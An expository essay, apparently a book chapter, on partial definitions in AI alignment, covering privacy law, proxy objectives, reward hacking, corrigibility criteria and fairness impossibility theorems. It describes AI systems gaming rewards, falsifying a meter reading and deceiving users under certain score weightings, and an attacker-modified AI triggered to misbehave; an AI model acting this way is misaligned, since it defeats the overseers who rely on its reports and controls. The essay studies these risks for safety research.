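A developer who has neither an ideal nor a safe baseline can still name one thing that any acceptable AI must do, such as keep a secret or shut down when told to. A *partial definition* makes one such property precise, without claiming that it is enough for good behavior. The bakery's supplier list is an example. Most definitions in cryptography are also partial. A secure channel, for instance, doesn't ensure that the messages sent over it are true.

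### The case for working piece by piece

Aaronson recommended this approach in his interview with Filan. When a field has neither a mathematical theory nor data, he said, researchers should look for small pieces of the problem that have one or the other. His example was string theory, where physicists lack both experiments and a full definition of the theory but have made progress on parts they can define separately. He also compared alignment to the P versus NP problem, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Nobody has answered it, but researchers have solved many problems that, as far as he can tell, they would have had to solve on any route to an answer. He admitted that this doesn't show how much work remains.

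The approach looks more promising if we ask less of alignment. Suppose we count the problem as solved once people can build very capable AI agents and get most of the benefits, without those agents taking power from them. Then nobody has to specify what people would want after centuries of reflection. People don't know this about each other, but they mostly manage to live together by following ordinary norms against lying, stealing and violence. An AI that reliably gave honest answers might help with much of what those norms don't cover. The bakery's owner could ask it whether a payment would lead to anything she would regret if she knew about it, then decide for herself. Honesty has hard cases too, but it is probably simpler to define than everything she values.

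### Singling someone out

In privacy law, a partial definition settled a practical question. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, doesn't apply to anonymous data, and one of its tests for anonymity is whether someone could "single out" a person. A popular technique called *k*-anonymity blurs records, for instance by replacing ages with age ranges, until each record looks the same as at least *k* − 1 others. An EU advisory body had concluded that *k*-anonymity removes the risk of singling out, while differential privacy "may not".

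*Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (Cohen and Nissim, 2019) defined the legal phrase precisely enough to test these conclusions. An attacker sees what a company publishes and writes a description. The attacker *isolates* someone if the description fits exactly one person in the original data.

No method of publishing can prevent isolation entirely. Among 365 random people, the description "born on March 15" fits exactly one with a probability of about 37%, even if the company publishes nothing. In general, a description that fits a fraction *w* of the population isolates one of *n* people with probability

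*n* · *w* · (1 − *w*)ⁿ⁻¹.

For a description that fits one person in a million, the chance is only about 0.04% when *n* is 365. Cohen and Nissim therefore call a method secure if it doesn't let any attacker use very rare descriptions to isolate people noticeably more often than would happen by chance. The baseline has to depend on how rare the description is. If it were always 37%, a company could publish someone's complete record 20% of the time and still pass.

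*K*-anonymity fails this test. Suppose *k* is 5, and a published table shows a group of five patients from one village who are in their early forties and take the same unusual medicine. The attacker adds a condition that one person in five meets and that has nothing to do with the table, such as having a phone number that ends in 0 or 1. The probability that exactly one of the five patients meets it is 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The group's traits and this condition together form a description so specific that it would almost never isolate anyone by chance. Differential privacy passes the test, so Cohen and Nissim reached the opposite conclusions from the advisory body.

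They did this without a complete definition of privacy. They assumed that the attacker knows nothing about the people in the data beyond what the company publishes, and that the data are a random sample. Both assumptions make the test easier to pass, so a method that fails it can't be said to anonymize all personal data. A method that passes may still be inadequate, because someone might link a person's records across databases or infer facts about that person.

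Methods that each pass the test can also fail when used together. Suppose a company publishes a secret key computed from part of its data, and later publishes one person's record encrypted with that key. Cohen and Nissim show that each release can pass the test on its own, although anyone who has both can read the record. They consider this a serious weakness, because they think a reasonable definition of privacy should still hold when a company publishes more than once.

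### What happens when an AI maximizes part of what people want

Cohen and Nissim used their definition to reject a bad method. A developer might instead tell an AI to maximize its score on a partial definition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) that this can lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes.

In their model, a person values several features of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. The AI's objective leaves out at least one feature, and the AI keeps improving its score. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the AI could still reduce that feature to increase one its objective includes.

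This isn't always a disaster. Let U(*s*) be the true value of a state *s*, and let C(*s*) ≤ 0 mean that resources allow it. The theorem concerns the set

{ *s* : C(*s*) ≤ 0 and U(*s*) ≥ *u* }.

Suppose this set is *compact* for every *u*. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than *u*. Then optimizing any incomplete objective eventually brings the true value down to *u* or below, however low *u* is, provided an omitted feature can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse.

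For example, suppose an AI divides 10 units between *a* and *b*, which for the bakery might be flour and wages. The true value is ln *a* + ln *b*, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before, and running out of either is terrible. Suppose also that *b* can't go below 0.01.

| Instruction to the AI | *a* | *b* | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize ln *a* + ln *b* | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
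| Maximize *a* | 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |
| Maximize *a*, but keep *b* at 2 or more | 8 | 2 | 2.77 |

The further *b* could fall, the more damage the second instruction would do, without limit. But if the true value were *a* + *b*, the same instruction would do no harm, because the total is 10 however the AI divides it. The theorem applies when people need some of everything.

The damage may not show at first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulate a system that recommends content, where the true value is the sum of ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. When the system optimizes only the first two, the true value rises for a while and then falls below where it started. The same eventually happens with any other pair.

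The last row of the table suggests that a partial definition can be used safely as a constraint where it would fail as an objective. "Keep *b* at 2 or more" leaves out *a*, just as "maximize *a*" leaves out *b*. But an AI can fully satisfy the first instruction and then stop taking from *a*, whereas it can always do a little better on the second.

The constraint protects only what someone has thought to name. If the true value also includes ln *c*, an AI that maximizes *a* and keeps *b* at 2 will push *c* down to 0.01. The true value is then ln 7.99 + ln 2 + ln 0.01, or about −1.83, whereas an even split would have given 3.61. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest having the AI leave every unnamed feature as it is. This would protect *c*, but they concede that it is hard to make an AI avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things.

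### When is a simplified objective safe?

Some incomplete objectives might be harmless even without a constraint. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for them. They call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two ways of behaving, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected total rewards under each function. Switching from π to π′ then looks like an improvement by one measure and a loss by the other.

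Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. If the robot earns a point only for the attic, its reward and the owner's are hackable, because the robot will prefer cleaning only the attic to cleaning the other two rooms. If it earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom, the two rewards are not hackable. The robot may leave the kitchen dirty, but it never prefers cleaning a set of rooms that the owner values less.

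This depends on the robot making a definite choice about each room. Suppose it can also act at random. Always cleaning only the attic earns 1 point and is worth 1 to the owner. Always cleaning the kitchen, and the attic 90% of the time, earns only 0.9 points but is worth 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an AI can choose any probabilities for its actions, an unhackable reward must rank all behaviors exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards ranks all behaviors equally. If the AI has only a finite list of behaviors, there is always an unhackable reward that ranks them differently from the true reward and still ranks some above others. But a developer can't always get one just by ignoring some of the distinctions that the true reward makes.

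A reward for a narrow task is therefore hackable with respect to people's broader values whenever the AI can randomize freely. Skalse and colleagues suggest that constraints or quantilizers may be more promising than rewards. They also warn that their definition is "arguably too strict". For example, an AI learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover how to solve climate change, so it hardly matters if its reward ranks doing so below washing dishes.

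Later work relaxed the definition. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) requires that the simplified reward correlate with the true one under some base policy, and counts it as hackable only if optimizing it leads to less true reward than the base policy gets. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a way to correct a reward function and proves that the result isn't hackable in this weaker sense. The guarantee is relative to the base policy, so its value depends on how good that policy is.

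John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, drew a more demanding conclusion from failures of this kind. He argued in 2022 that optimization breaks approximate measures, and that only a formula that captures a concept exactly will survive it. One of his examples is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an AI that must keep X secret publishes Y = X². The correlation between X and Y is zero, so a rule against correlation would allow this. But Y reveals whether X is 0. The mutual information is

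I(X; Y) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) · log₂ [ *p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*)) ] ≈ 0.92 bits.

A rule that keeps the mutual information between X and Y at zero would forbid it, along with every other way of leaking X through Y, because seeing Y would then not help anyone guess X.

Wentworth's argument is a good reason to distrust rough measures, even as constraints. In the example with *a* and *b*, an AI optimizing for *a* has an incentive to get around the floor on *b*. If it makes the developer's meter for *b* read 2 when *b* is really 0.01, the value drops back to −2.30. But the argument doesn't rule out partial definitions. Mutual information, for example, measures secrecy exactly and covers nothing else. A constraint doesn't have to protect everything, but it has to be exact about what it does protect, at least in every state the AI can reach.

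### An AI that lets people correct it

People can also make up for an incomplete objective by changing it as they go. Suppose the AI has given 8 of the 10 units to *a* and 2 to *b*. The owner wants more *b*, so she tells the AI to raise it and checks after each unit. The true value rises from 2.77 to 3.04, 3.18 and then 3.22, where she stops. She only has to notice which of the two she would rather have more of, without ever writing down ln *a* + ln *b*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this for an AI that wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than people can react. If the owner waited too long to check, the AI would keep raising *b* until *a* was nearly gone.

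The AI must also let her change its instructions. In 2015 Nate Soares and three colleagues called this property *corrigibility* and gave five criteria for it:

1. The AI shuts down when asked.
2. It doesn't stop people from pressing the shutdown button.
3. It doesn't try to get the button pressed.
4. Any AI it creates also meets these criteria.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to guarantee them. In the basic version, which leaves out the fourth criterion, the AI plays a single round with a person. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, propose an action and wait for approval, or switch itself off. It receives five scores:

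- U₁, for deference, is 1 if it waits and −1 if it doesn't.
- U₂, for switch access, falls below 0 if it changes the probability that the off switch works.
- U₃, for truthfulness, is 1 if everything it tells the person is true and −1 otherwise.
- U₄, for caution, falls below 0 if its action changes how well it could pursue a range of other goals.
- U₅, for usefulness, lies between −B and B.

The AI maximizes α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅. Nayebi sets the weights so that deference outweighs anything the AI could gain by bypassing the person. For example, if B is 1 and the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, the AI loses 20 points on deference by acting without approval. It could gain at most 12 points on truthfulness, 5 on caution and 2 on usefulness, and it gains nothing on switch access by bypassing the switch. The total gain is at most 19 points, so the AI waits. Nayebi proves that an AI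 with suitable weights always waits, tells the truth and takes the most cautious option, then does its task as well as those priorities allow.

He also proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are independent. A corrigible AI can do harm if the person approves bad proposals. To show that people benefit on average, he assumes that the person switches the AI off whenever its action would be worse than doing nothing, and that having it off isn't harmful on average. During the bakery's flood, the owner is in the hospital and can't approve proposals or switch the AI off, so an AI that always waits for approval would leave every bill unpaid.

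Two of the scores also measure less than their names suggest. An AI that leaves late fees out of its monthly summary gets full marks for truthfulness, because it has stated nothing false. Switch access seems to have a bug. Nayebi counts the switch as working if pressing it leads to a shutdown state, but his list of shutdown states includes every state that can follow a press, even one in which someone has cut the wire and the AI carries on. The switch therefore counts as working whatever the AI does to it, and U₂ is always 0. A separate list of states in which the AI is off would fix this. The single-round result depends mostly on U₁, so it would probably still hold.

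Nayebi extends the guarantee to many rounds, and to AIs that create copies of themselves, but the conditions are severe. An AI that cares about the future might break a rule now in order to score more later, so each safety margin has to exceed everything it could gain that way. Let γ be the weight it gives to the next round relative to this one. The theorem requires each margin to be larger than

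2 · (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) · γ/(1 − γ).

One of the margins is smaller than α₄, and the sum in brackets is larger than 4α₄ because α₄ is the smallest of its first four weights. So α₄ must exceed 8α₄ · γ/(1 − γ), which is possible only if γ is below 1/9. The theorem therefore applies only to an AI that gives the next round less than a ninth of the weight it gives this one. Even then, the bound on the probability of a violation multiplies the AI's errors by a factor that exceeds 400 million within ten rounds. The guarantee that people benefit applies only if the AI makes no errors, because with any error it would require the AI's average usefulness to be above the maximum, B.

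Nayebi concludes that the remaining work is the ordinary machine-learning task of estimating the five scores accurately. That may be fair for a single round, but an AI that plans a month of payments would need a better theorem. Such a theorem could draw on *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019), which proved that a different safety layer keeps an AI corrigible in a large class of "non-hostile universes", where nothing is strong enough to break the layer.

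Nayebi also shows that no program can decide, for every AI that an attacker might have modified, whether it will ever violate the criteria. An attacker could make an AI misbehave exactly when some computation finishes, and no general method can tell whether an arbitrary computation will finish. He therefore proposes checking only a fixed number of steps.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a general three-part framework for proving safety properties. A *safety specification* describes which effects on the world are acceptable, a *world model* predicts the effects of the AI's actions, and a *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

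For the bakery, the specification might be that the account always holds enough for the next month's wages. The world model would predict the bakery's income and bills, and the verifier would approve a payment only if it could show, with a probability of, say, 99%, that the account would still cover those wages. In the flood, the AI would pay the staff before the mill. The owner would have to think of protecting wages in advance, but would not have to foresee a flood.

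Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0, for no specification, to 7, for one that "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts". Level 3 covers rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalize, and level 6 covers comprehensive rules that take great effort to write. They also require that an AI could in principle satisfy the specification completely, so that it has no reason to keep seeking more. A minimum balance for the wage account meets this requirement, but "make as much money as possible" doesn't.

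They accept that specifications get harder to write as AI systems become more general. To specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, someone has to define "harmful", and whether advice is harmful can depend on almost anything. A developer could instead forbid advice that the AI believes to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read a black-box model's beliefs. One of their suggestions is to write the specification in logic and use neural networks to interpret terms like "harm". The proof would then depend on those networks, with the same risk that an AI finds cases they get wrong.

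Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. The first is that the proof can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This may not be reassuring, since an error rate of 0.1% per step leaves a guarantee of only 37% after 1,000 steps. The second is that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would itself show that accurate prediction is possible. That seems right, but the predictions might come from an opaque network, and Dalrymple and colleagues want a model that people can audit. The third is that any approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

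*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, finds that accurate prediction alone doesn't make a system safe, because errors in what it observes, remembers or does can still lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic one that a verifier can analyze, and measure how much the two differ. The flood would be a hard test for either kind of model, because a model that has learned from ordinary months may badly overestimate the next month's income.

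### When good properties conflict

Adding constraints one at a time can eventually leave an AI with no acceptable option. For example, if it must divide 10 units between *a* and *b*, no division satisfies both "keep *a* at 5 or more" and "keep *b* at 6 or more". This conflict is obvious, but others were found only by proving a theorem.

In 2016, journalists at ProPublica examined software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would commit another crime. Among defendants who didn't reoffend, the software had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The company behind it replied that a high rating meant about the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both claims could be true. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, soon proved that ratings that are fair in one of these senses generally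 can't be fair in the other.

Suppose a lender uses an AI to flag applicants who will default. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, and 50 people in group A and 20 in group B would default. In each group, the lender wants the AI to flag 80% of the people who would default and 80% of its flags to be correct.

| | Would default | Caught | Flagged in all | Flagged wrongly | Share of good borrowers flagged |
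|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 40 | 50 | 10 of 50 | 20% |
| Group B | 20 | 16 | 20 | 4 of 80 | 5% |

A flag means an 80% chance of default in both groups, but someone who would repay the loan is four times as likely to be flagged in group A. To match group A's 20% rate, the lender could wrongly flag 16 people in group B instead of 4. But then only 16 of the 32 flags in group B would be right, so a flag would mean an 80% chance of default in group A and a 50% chance in group B.

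Chouldechova's formula shows why no cleverer AI of this kind can escape. If *p* is the share of a group that would default, *v* the share of flags that are right, and *c* the share of defaulters caught, then

share of good borrowers flagged = *p*/(1 − *p*) · (1 − *v*)/*v* · *c*.

If *v* and *c* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the left side must differ too, unless the AI never flags anyone wrongly or never catches anyone. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. Their three fairness conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or both groups default at the same rate.

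Someone skeptical of partial definitions could take this as evidence against them. Each condition looked like something any fair system should satisfy, but they can't all be satisfied together. A list of safety properties for AI might turn out the same way, and nobody would know until someone proved it. Nayebi avoids a contradiction by ranking his five scores, but the ranking also determines which property is given up when two conflict. With the weights 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, an AI would deceive its user if that were the only way to keep waiting for approval.

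The best reply is that finding the conflict was itself a result. Before 2016, a court or a lender could promise both kinds of fairness, and critics could demand both. The theorems showed that no software can provide both when the groups' rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Cleve's theorem exposed a similar conflict in coin tossing, and cryptographers responded by choosing which part of the ideal to give up.

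That choice can depend on how the lender uses the flag. If the lender refuses every flagged applicant, the main concern may be how often it turns away people who would have repaid. If a flag only prompts a loan officer to take a closer look, equal reliability for both groups may matter more.
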